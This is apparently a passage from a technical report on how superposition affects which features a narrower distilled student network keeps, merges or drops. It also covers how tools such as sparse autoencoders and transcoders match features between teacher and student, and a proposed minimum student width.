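In weak superposition, the student has a quarter as many clean features as the teacher. The 1,000th most frequent feature is clean in the teacher and absent from the student. The 20,000th is absent from both, so distillation can't have removed it.

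In strong superposition, both networks represent all the features, but the mean squared overlap is four times as large in the student. The rarest features may overlap more than this average suggests. At the teacher's width of 1,024, the $m^2/2$ limit is over 500,000, so all 50,000 directions could be nearly perpendicular. At the student's width of 256, the limit is about 33,000, so about 17,000 of the rarest features would have larger overlaps.

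Even the average increase can make a rare feature much harder to detect. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 10,000, and 20 other features are active on every input. If the interference follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 0.16 in the teacher and 0.32 in the student. If any reading above 1 counts as a detection, both networks catch about 500 of the 1,000 true occurrences in ten million inputs, but the teacher gives almost no false detections while the student gives nearly 10,000. Raising the student's threshold to 1.5 cuts its false detections to about 17, but it then catches only a quarter of the true occurrences.

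To find out which regime a student is in, a researcher can use linear read-outs to check whether a rare feature that the teacher represents is absent from the student (dropped) or present with more noise (packed). The test needs many examples of the feature, because with only a few, a noisy feature looks like an absent one. The way loss changes with width is weaker evidence, because weak superposition also gives a loss proportional to $1/m$ when feature frequencies are proportional to $1/i^2$.

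### Weight decay and width

Liu and colleagues switched the toy model between weak and strong superposition with weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Enough weight decay produced weak superposition. For strong superposition they used a negative setting, which pushed the length of each feature's direction towards 1. This worked for a wide range of frequency distributions, and at the same width the networks in strong superposition had lower losses.

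Rare features are probably the most vulnerable to weight decay. It shrinks their weights at every step, and the inputs that would strengthen those weights again seldom occur. Two students with the same width and transfer data but different weight decay might therefore differ in whether a rare feature is missing or only noisy.

Reducing width can also cause a network to drop features on its own. Guo and colleagues trained toy models without weight decay on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were alike. These networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, so they had superposition and dropped features at the same time. At widths of about 350 and above, every feature had a direction.

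Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, while the interference from keeping it grows as the network narrows. Below some width, dropping the feature is therefore better. That width is larger when more features are active at once. It is also larger when feature frequencies are uneven, because the rarest features are the last to get directions. On this account, as students get narrower, they should first represent all features with more noise and then begin to drop them, starting with the rarest. Features divided clearly into kept and dropped groups only when their frequencies fell no faster than about $1/i$. With steeper distributions, the lengths of the directions shrank gradually from frequent to rare features.

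### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the token's row in the output matrix, which turns the final residual-stream vector into logits. They concluded that the models are in strong superposition because no row had a length of zero, even though there are far more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the residual stream, but the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a curve to them.

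In a fit to the models' losses, the loss fell with width $m$ as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, after allowing for a constant that depended on the model family and the test data. This is close to the prediction for strong superposition. Weak superposition predicts a much slower fall for token frequencies, since the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is roughly proportional to $1/i$.

The link to rare features in a student is indirect because tokens are only a stand-in for features such as "legal French", and every token has a row in the output matrix before training begins. A row of nonzero length also doesn't show that the model can distinguish its token from others. Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition only if a decoder can recover each one to a stated accuracy.

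Random directions also produce overlaps close to $1/m$, so matching that value is not a demanding test either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, generated seven sets of random directions, and in all of them the mean squared interference under the best linear read-out was within 0.05% of the Welch bound. In the toy model, training usually made the overlaps between frequent features more even than those between random directions. For the language models, the $1/m$ pattern mainly shows that the rows are spread out instead of crowded into a few directions.

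The output matrix also can't show how earlier layers represent features. Wider models in these families tend to be deeper, so the loss exponent reflects both width and depth. Liu and colleagues note that the language models did not need negative weight decay to reach strong superposition, and suggest that the softmax loss may favour it. Weight decay may therefore matter less in a real student than in the toy model. Liu and colleagues did not compare any student with its teacher.

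### How quickly a student learns rare features

A student may also lack a rare feature because training ended too soon. In one version of Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill used a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. A student that is too small and one that has trained too briefly would then lack the same rare skills. This version may overestimate the training time needed, because according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

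*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast a student learns from a teacher in a toy model. The teacher multiplies each of 1,024 feature values by a fixed weight, and the student learns to produce the same outputs. If the student also has 1,024 dimensions, it learns each feature separately. After training for time $t$, its weight for feature $i$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$ times the teacher's, where $\lambda_i$ is roughly proportional to the feature's frequency. The student therefore learns the most frequent features first. Partway through training, it had learned only about 400 of the features.

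The compressed student uses a fixed random matrix to map the features into fewer dimensions, and trains a smaller matrix in that space. Each weight in the smaller matrix affects a mixture of frequent and rare features, so the student learns all of them in parallel. Its loss fell roughly as $1/t$ for every frequency distribution that Chen and colleagues tested. With frequencies proportional to $1/i^{1.1}$, their theory predicts that the loss of the uncompressed student falls only as $1/t^{0.09}$. For part of the training, a student with 512 dimensions had a lower loss than the theory predicts for one with 1,024. But the compressed student eventually stopped improving. Narrower students stopped at a higher loss, which scaled as $1/K^{1.30}$ with their width $K$.

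This result doesn't show that narrow students keep their rare features. The random matrix gives every feature a direction of length 1, so the compressed student can't drop any. Chen and colleagues also trained students that could adjust this matrix, and the loss still fell roughly as $1/t$, but they measured the overall loss, not which features remained. A similar average loss can also hide a much larger error on rare features than on frequent ones, because rare features are active on so few inputs. With frequencies proportional to $1/i^{1.1}$, the most frequent feature is active about 2,000 times as often as the rarest.

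Testing the student at several points in training would help separate the two causes. If rare features are still appearing at the end, training was probably too short. If they are present but their noise has stopped falling, the student's width is the more likely cause.

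## When related features are merged

The calculations so far have mostly treated features as independent, but in real text they often occur together. A contract, for example, tends to contain both legal vocabulary and formal grammar. Features that usually occur together are candidates for merging, because a single direction can represent both with little error. Representing them with opposite directions would work poorly, because they would cancel when both are active.

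### Two features and one direction

Take two features $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1, whose correlation is $\rho$. Suppose that a linear student has one dimension for both. The variances of their sum and difference, scaled to length 1, are

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1+\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1-\rho.$$

The variances along the normalized sum and difference of $a$ and $b$, $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, add up to the total variance of 2. For positive $\rho$, no single direction captures more variance than the sum. Storing only the sum keeps $(1+\rho)/2$ of the total variance, which is 90% at $\rho = 0.8$. Storing only $a$ keeps 50%. If the student also uses $a$ to predict $b$, it recovers $\rho^2$ of the variance of $b$, which raises the share kept to 82% at the same $\rho$.

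When the student merges features $a$ and $b$, it loses the difference between them. An input with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ produces the same activation as one with $a = b = ½$. This matters exactly when one feature occurs without the other.

A ReLU makes the opposed pair possible too. Suppose each feature is either off or fully on, and is on for 1% of inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, $b$ is then active on about 80% of the inputs where $a$ is. The expected squared errors follow from the toy model's definitions:

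| Arrangement in one dimension | Independent features | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 0.0002 | 0.0160 |
| One feature dropped | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Merged | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |

When two features are equally frequent, merging them works better than dropping one if they have any positive correlation. Merging also works better than representing them in opposite directions if each feature is active on more than a third of the inputs where the other is active.

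The linear calculation extends to larger families. If $k$ features all have correlation $\rho$ with each other, their common direction has variance $1+(k-1)\rho$, and each of the $k-1$ directions that distinguish them has variance $1-\rho$. For ten features with a correlation of 0.5, these variances are 5.5 and 0.5. A linear student with few dimensions would store the common directions of many such families before storing any direction that distinguishes features within a family.

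### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training toy networks on sets of correlated features, which switch on and off together but vary independently in strength. Where possible, the networks put the features of a set at right angles to each other. In a larger network with two such sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole was in superposition. With less room, the networks placed correlated features close together, with positive overlap. With less room still, they merged the features into their sum. In anti-correlated sets, where only one feature can be active at a time, the features tended to overlap, especially in opposite directions, which adds no error if the two are never active together.

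In one experiment, six features formed three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction. When the features were densest, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

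A high correlation was therefore not enough to merge a pair. In this design, the correlation within a pair is $3(1-p)/(4-3p)$, where $p$ is the frequency. This is about 0.75 for very sparse features, which stayed separate, and 0.6 at a frequency of 50%. Density has a stronger effect than correlation because dense pairs are often active alongside other pairs, so a crowded arrangement produces more errors. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

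Merging can also be a stage in training. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three dimensions on two correlated sets of three features, it first learned a linear solution like PCA, and only later a better one that separated the features. A student whose training stops early may have merged features that it has the capacity to represent separately.

### When overlap helps

Features in real text are correlated in more complicated patterns than pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so every word is a known feature with realistic correlations.

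In the trained networks, many words are read more accurately when related words are also present. If feature directions were random and nearly perpendicular, interference would only add noise, and a feature would be read most accurately when active alone. "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1, but words such as "December" overlap with it positively and raise the reading. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test inputs that contained "Christmas". When the related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading of it.

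"Beatles" and the band members' surnames depended even more on context. The network barely reconstructed them in isolation but explained more than half of their variance in real text. A student that represents a rare feature this way would do well on typical passages and fail on unusual ones. It might recognise a clause of legal French in a contract but miss the same clause in a cookbook.

A model also needs smaller weights when related words share a direction. If $d$ features each have a direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to $d$, while the total for the best linear projection onto $m$ dimensions is only $m$. Weight decay and narrow layers should therefore both favour helpful overlap. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters reappeared at 800 when they added weight decay.

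Words can overlap in this way without being merged. The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear together. No two were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered them, explaining 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues note that the pairs in the earlier toy model were correlated too simply for this, so PCA put both members of a pair on the same point.

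The arrangement also changes with width. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, networks with six to ten arranged them in opposed pairs, and in networks with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. A teacher and a narrower student could therefore represent the same family of features with quite different geometry. In the Wikipedia networks, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another at a smaller width than the Roman numerals, which are rarer.

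### Lack of room or a useful relation

Features may share a subspace because the network has too few dimensions to separate them all or because the relation between them is useful. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues call the first case incidental interference and the second structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra almost never appear in the same text, so a network can save space by using the same dimensions for both. Days of the week may share a subspace because their positions in it represent their order.

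Their worked example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. These two groups can be found from the matrix $WW^\top$ without knowing in advance which features belong together. Its eigenspaces, the subspaces that it only stretches or shrinks, are the plane and the axis, and features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. Ivanov and colleagues prove that every feature lies in a single eigenspace if the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The total came close to that number in 3,200 toy training runs, but they have not tested the condition in real networks.

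The triangle also differs from merging, which keeps what features have in common and loses their differences. The triangle's three directions add up to zero, so the network keeps only the differences between rock, paper and scissors.

Geometry alone cannot show why features share a subspace. The three unrelated features on the clock face form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together, as it does for the months. But this check can miss a useful relation. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock-like scale arrange the numbers in a circle because they use the sine and cosine of each position to calculate the answer, even though the numbers are uncorrelated in the training data. If a teacher arranges a family of features in a circle for a reason like this, the same circle in its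 student is not evidence that the student is short of space.

### How much the arrangement varies between training runs

If correlations determine where features go, networks trained from different random starting weights should arrange them alike. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), using small networks that receive evidence for several classes, compress it, and pick the class with the most evidence. They trained ten networks in each condition. For each network, they listed the cosine similarity of every pair of class directions, then correlated the lists for each pair of networks. Rotating all of a network's directions together does not change its list.

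| Inputs | 6 classes, width 2 | 30 classes, width 10 | 90 classes, width 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the global condition, the classes form a ring, and neighbours are often active together. This fixed the order of the classes around the ring in every network. When the classes were paired, the two members of each pair were at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement was not fixed. This explains why similarity in the larger networks was only slightly higher than for uncorrelated inputs.

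Image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output also had similar patterns of class overlap across runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The exception was a classifier pretrained on millions of other images, which made almost no mistakes on the ten classes tested. Its classes were about equally far apart, but in a different order in each run. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the consistent patterns come from the classes a network has difficulty distinguishing.

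The results suggest that students of the same width, trained on the same data, should merge mostly the same families of features. If one such student merges a feature and another keeps it separate, width alone cannot explain the difference. The results do not show that a student will copy its teacher's geometry, because each comparison used networks of the same width.

### The prediction for a student

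As a student gets narrower, it should lose fine distinctions inside a family of features before it loses the family. Suppose French text makes up 1% of the transfer data and legal French 0.1%, both features are on/off and equally important, and a linear student has only one direction to represent both. The best direction is almost entirely "French text". It keeps 92% of the pair's combined variance and 99.9% of the variance of "French text", but only 12% of the variance of "legal French". The student would still represent a French contract as French, but would barely distinguish it from a French recipe.

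In the Wikipedia networks, too, even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance clustered with related words. At a width of 200, the network still reconstructed many scientific words poorly, but it had already learned roughly where they belonged, with separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

Frequency alone could produce the same order of losses, since a family is at least as common as any of its members. A fair test would compare legal French with an unrelated feature that is equally frequent and important to the teacher's outputs. If merging matters, the narrow student should still represent legal French as part of its family, while the unrelated feature may be lost entirely. The test would also need a read-out trained on labelled examples, because a sparse autoencoder can itself merge features that the network represents separately.

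The training objective can blur fine distinctions too, or the teacher may lack them to begin with. According to *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026), image students need a higher temperature to learn the relations between closely related classes, because each class may closely resemble ten or more others instead of two or three. In *FiGKD* (2025), the student imitates only the fine detail in the teacher's predictions and learns the overall class from the correct labels, which improved results on tasks with subtle distinctions. If a student learns a distinction after a change to the objective but not to its width, it had room for that distinction, though it may have given up something else.

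The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a narrow student that can distinguish French contracts from French recipes but can't distinguish French from English. It would also count against the prediction if, after matching for frequency and importance, students did not lose distinctions within families sooner than distinctions between unrelated features, or if they confused legal French with unrelated topics as often as with other kinds of French text.

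## How features are counted and matched between two networks

The toy models start from a known list of features. For a real teacher or student, researchers have to estimate the list from activations, and an error in the estimate can make it look as if the student has lost a feature.

### From activations to a list of features

Most such lists come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To train one, a researcher runs the network on a large sample of text and records one layer's activation vector $x$ for each token. The SAE rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary:

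$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the $K$ remaining entries' directions, each multiplied by its score. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Some SAEs have no fixed $K$ and penalise the sum of the scores instead. Researchers label an entry by reading the passages where its score is highest, so an entry that scores highest on French contracts would be labelled "legal French".

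The researcher chooses the number of entries before training. A dictionary with 8,192 entries is therefore no evidence that the network has 8,192 features.

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Each entry describes a step in the layer's computation. The encoder holds the pattern that triggers the step, and the decoder holds what the step adds to the residual stream. A crosscoder can read the teacher's and the student's activations on the same token, compute one shared list of scores, and reconstruct each network's activations with a separate decoder. Each entry then has one direction in the teacher and another in the student, even if the two networks have different widths. If the student's direction has a length near zero, the student may lack that feature.

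### Four tests for a feature in the student

If the teacher's dictionary has a feature for legal French, a researcher can look for the same feature in the student by matching weights, correlating activations, fitting a probe or intervening in the student's computation.

To match weights, the researcher takes the cosine similarity between the teacher's direction and every direction in the student's dictionary, and keeps the highest. This requires both networks to use the same space. A vector of 1,024 numbers has no dot product with one of 256, and even two networks of equal width can use unrelated axes. Weight matching works best for a student layer that replaces a single layer inside the teacher, because both layers read from and write to the same residual stream. A close match is good evidence of a copy, but a poor match can mean the feature was packed, merged or dropped. In *Comparing Sparsified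 MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a narrowed copy of a Gemma layer still reproduced the effects of some neurons that had no close match in its weights.

Correlating activations can match features whatever the widths of the two networks. The researcher runs both networks on the same text and checks which student entry rises and falls with the teacher's. A noisy but specific match suggests that the feature is packed. If the same student entry is the best match for both legal French and French recipes, the student has probably merged the two features. If no entry matches, the student may have dropped the feature, or its dictionary may have divided the feature among several entries.

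The threshold for a match matters a great deal. Suppose the student has only an on/off feature for French, which is active on 1% of tokens. If a tenth of the French text is legal, this feature has a correlation of 0.31 with the teacher's feature for legal French. If half of it is legal, the correlation is 0.71, and a researcher who counts anything above 0.7 as a match would miss that the student has merged legal French with other French. Matching rare features also takes a lot of text, because a million tokens contain only about ten examples of a feature that is active on one token in 100,000.

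A probe is a read-out fitted to labelled examples, like the two linear read-outs that separated French contracts from English text and from French recipes. It doesn't require a dictionary for the student, and two such probes together can show whether a feature is packed, merged or dropped. But a probe can succeed without a dedicated feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that individual neurons could detect them with a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the text that most strongly activated the selected neurons almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder entries it did for 75.6% of the phrases.

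An intervention tests whether the student uses the information that a probe detects. The researcher removes or strengthens the candidate direction and records how the output changes. If strengthening the direction makes legal vocabulary more likely in contracts but doesn't affect recipes, the student probably has a separate feature. If strengthening it changes all French text in the same way, the feature is probably merged. If the output doesn't change, the student may have dropped the feature, it may represent the feature without using it, or another part of the network may compensate.

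Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder entries linked to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing all of them cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of training the transcoder. But the 24 seem to matter once the other 63 are gone, so a test that removed them alone may have missed a real contribution because the 63 compensated.

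### A test with known answers

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested SAEs and transcoders on a language model whose units they knew. The model, which they trained on short children's stories, has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of sum an SAE is designed to recover. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated it from passages that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary network with the same loss.

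An SAE and a transcoder were trained on the middle layer, each with 8,192 entries and $K = 8$, so both had the right size and sparsity. Each true output vector was matched to the closest learned direction, and the cosine similarities were averaged. The average was 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions and 0.709 for the transcoder's. By comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.23.

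The SAE scored low even though it reconstructed activations well, with an error of 3.8% of the variance (the transcoder's was 1%). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using directions that the network itself doesn't use, while a transcoder also has to reproduce the computation. Every SAE variant they tried scored between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder still scored higher when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's. These results come from one layer of a very small model, but the conditions were more favourable to the SAE than those in a real student would be.

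A teacher's feature may therefore fail to match any of the student's because of errors in the tool, even if both networks represent it. Suppose a researcher trains separate SAEs on two identical networks. If both SAEs recover the true directions with a cosine of 0.465 and their errors are unrelated, their directions for the same feature would have a cosine of about $0.465^2 = 0.22$, no better than the closest random direction. For two transcoders, the cosine would be about 0.50. Real errors are probably partly shared, which would raise both numbers, but a researcher using a threshold of 0.7 could still conclude that many features were lost when none were.

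### Tool errors that look like a student's losses

Training favours whatever reduces the average error most, so a dictionary with too few entries leaves out features, just as a narrow network does. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The share of the layer's neurons with a close match rose from 78% with 32,000 entries to 93% with 256,000. In a layer of a Qwen model, neurons that fired more were more likely to get an entry. If a rare feature has no entry in the student's dictionary, the student will appear to have dropped it, even if a probe could read it easily.

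Absorption affects features when one implies another. Suppose the directions for French text and legal French are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation for a French contract is their sum. If the SAE penalises total scores, the penalty is 2 for using both entries but only 1.41 for using a single entry that points along the sum. Training can therefore produce an entry that covers both features on contracts, and the general French entry stays off there. If this happens only in the student's dictionary, the student appears to have lost the French feature on contracts, even though a probe for French would still succeed on them. Absorption is not inevitable, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't find it in their standard transcoders.

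Hedging is a similar blend that arises when the dictionary is too small. Suppose the dictionary has an entry for French but none for legal French, and half of all French text is legal. If the entry has the same score on all French text, its best direction is the average activation, which is the French direction plus half of the legal one. This blend has a cosine of 0.89 with the true French direction. The student then appears to have merged the two features, even though they are at right angles in its activations.

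Random starting weights cause the largest discrepancies. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same Gemma layer with different seeds and counted an entry as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a close match in the other transcoder. About 9,800 of 32,000 entries were shared in the smallest pair, but only 22,000 of a million in the largest. A researcher who trained a million-entry transcoder on a teacher and another, with a different seed, on an exact copy of it would conclude that the copy had lost about 98% of the features.

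Training a second dictionary on the teacher with a different random seed gives a baseline for how many features fail to match even within the same network. Only losses beyond this baseline can be attributed to the student. Features that appear in just one of the teacher's dictionaries are poor candidates for the comparison.

### Why the teacher's dictionary is unfair to the student

To avoid training two dictionaries, one can use a linear map to convert the student's activations to the teacher's width, then run them through the teacher's dictionary. This comparison is biased against the student because the teacher's dictionary has no entries for features that only the student has. Its encoder is also fitted to the teacher's directions and level of interference, so it can miss features that both networks have. For example, if the student represents legal French well, but in a direction that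 is 60 degrees from the teacher's after the map, the reading falls from 1 to 0.5. An entry that needs 0.6 to become active would stay off.

A better map can't always fix this. The map is fitted to minimise an average error, so rare features have little influence on it. Linear maps also can't correct some differences. For example, Prieto and colleagues' narrow networks arrange twelve features in a flat circle, while their wider ones arrange them in six opposed pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other. No linear map can turn the circle into those pairs.

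Running the student's dictionary on the teacher reverses the bias of running the teacher's dictionary on the student, so doing both gives some idea of how large the bias is. A crosscoder treats the two networks more equally if the researcher first scales their activations to similar sizes. Otherwise the network with larger activations dominates the training loss, and the crosscoder can lack entries for the other network's features just because that network's activations are smaller.

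### Measuring how crowded a representation is

Other measures summarise a whole layer in one number. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from an SAE's scores. They add up each entry's scores over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

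and crowding is $F/N$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions or neurons in the layer. Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$, so in a layer with two neurons the crowding is 2. If one entry has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only 1.18.

This weighting makes the measure almost insensitive to rare features. For example, if a teacher has 1,000 equally active features and another 1,000 that are each a thousandth as active, it has 1,008 effective features. A student that keeps the common features but loses all the rare ones still has 1,000 effective features.

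Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks in which five neurons represented up to 20 features. Values from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. An older measure, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons, worked on the toy networks' own weights but failed on the SAEs' weights. Effective rank and the participation ratio, which count the dimensions that activations mainly vary along, can't exceed the layer's width, so they can't show that a layer has more features than dimensions.

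The value of $F$ depends on the dictionary. When Bereska and colleagues used a weak sparsity penalty, $F$ kept rising as they added dictionary entries. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. "Identical" is ambiguous for a teacher and a narrower student, because their dictionaries could have the same number of entries or the same number of entries per dimension. Reporting $F$ under both settings would be safer.

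A lower $F$ in the student may also have a cause other than its width. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced $F$ by up to half in networks of the same width. We also can't tell from $F$ whether the student merged features or dropped them.

### Do most neurons have one job?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed the wrong unit. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 question how common such neurons are.

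In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

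In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many dictionary entries whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. In late layers, these entries typically accounted for about half of all entry activations, although they were a minority of the dictionary. They also made up most of the entries that recurred across seeds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

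If this holds for students, a researcher could correlate the teacher's neurons with the student's and avoid most of the problems with dictionaries. It would also change what a student with fewer neurons is likely to lose. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions merged related features into neurons for broader concepts and did not pack unrelated features together. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

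However, students' neurons may be less sparse and harder to interpret than those of the large models behind these estimates. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured the share of neurons that 23 models needed on each token to stay within the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four families of non-expert models. In Korznikov and colleagues' small non-expert networks, descriptions of neurons predicted their activity only a little better than chance.

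Depth also matters, because transcoder entries that match single neurons are scarce in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons are polysemantic. The evidence that single neurons are interpretable is strongest for strong activations in the later layers of large models, and is doubtful for many of the layers and model sizes that matter for distillation.

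Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In GUIDE, the teacher's 36 layers have about 442,000 of these neurons writing to 3,072 dimensions, or 144 neurons per dimension. The smallest student has about 132,000 neurons and 960 dimensions, or 138 per dimension. In both networks, most of these vectors must overlap with others, even if every neuron has one clear function.

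Neurons can be polysemantic even in a layer that has no more features than neurons. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles without lining up with neurons. If two features in a two-neuron layer point along the diagonals, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere.

A student whose MLP layers have too few neurons may never compute the distinction between legal French and other French. A student with enough neurons but a narrow residual stream may compute it in an early layer, then lose it among other signals before a later layer can use it. Examining neurons and transcoders is the better way to find a distinction that was never computed. A researcher would need to probe the residual stream at several depths to find one that was computed and then lost.

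## A proposed minimum width for a distilled student

The toy models predict which features a narrow student will lose first. In 2026, researchers proposed a formula for the smallest residual-stream width at which a student could represent all of the teacher's features. The formula uses the number of features and their sparsity, both measured with a sparse autoencoder trained on the teacher. According to the proposal, a narrower student permanently loses features, and more training can't lower its distillation loss past a certain floor.

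### The bound and its assumptions

Let $F$ be the number of features in the teacher and $\alpha$ their sparsity, which the formula treats as the same for all of them. A student of width $d$ can then represent at most $d \cdot g(\alpha)$ features, where

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If the features are numbered from most to least important, with importances $I_i$, the student's loss is at least the total importance of those that don't fit:

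$$L(d) \;\geq \sum_{i \,>\, d\,g(\alpha)} I_i.$$

This sum reaches zero at the critical width, $d^* = F/g(\alpha)$.

For example, take 40 features that are each inactive on 90% of inputs, with importances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The formula allows 4.3 features per dimension, so a student with five dimensions keeps the 21 most important. The other 19 make up 15% of the total importance. A student would need ten dimensions to keep all 40.

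The function $g$ comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If $k$ of the $m$ numbers are nonzero, roughly $k \ln(m/k)$ measurements are enough. On a typical input, $(1-\alpha)F$ of the $F$ features are active. Substituting $(1-\alpha)F$ for $k$ and $F$ for $m$ gives a width of $(1-\alpha)F\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, and dividing $F$ by that width gives $g(\alpha)$.

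The argument needs three assumptions. All features must be directions with about the same sparsity. The compressed-sensing width must be a real limit on what a trained layer can hold. The student must keep the most important features with no added loss and drop the rest entirely, with each dropped feature adding its full importance to the loss.

Real features differ in frequency by orders of magnitude, so a single $\alpha$ is a rough average. The compressed-sensing limit is also less definite than the formula makes it look. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the classical result that a width of some constant times $k\ln(m/k)$ is sufficient. Establishing a minimum width requires showing that no smaller width is enough, and it requires a value for the constant. The proposal sets the constant to 1, and a value of 2 would double the critical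 width.

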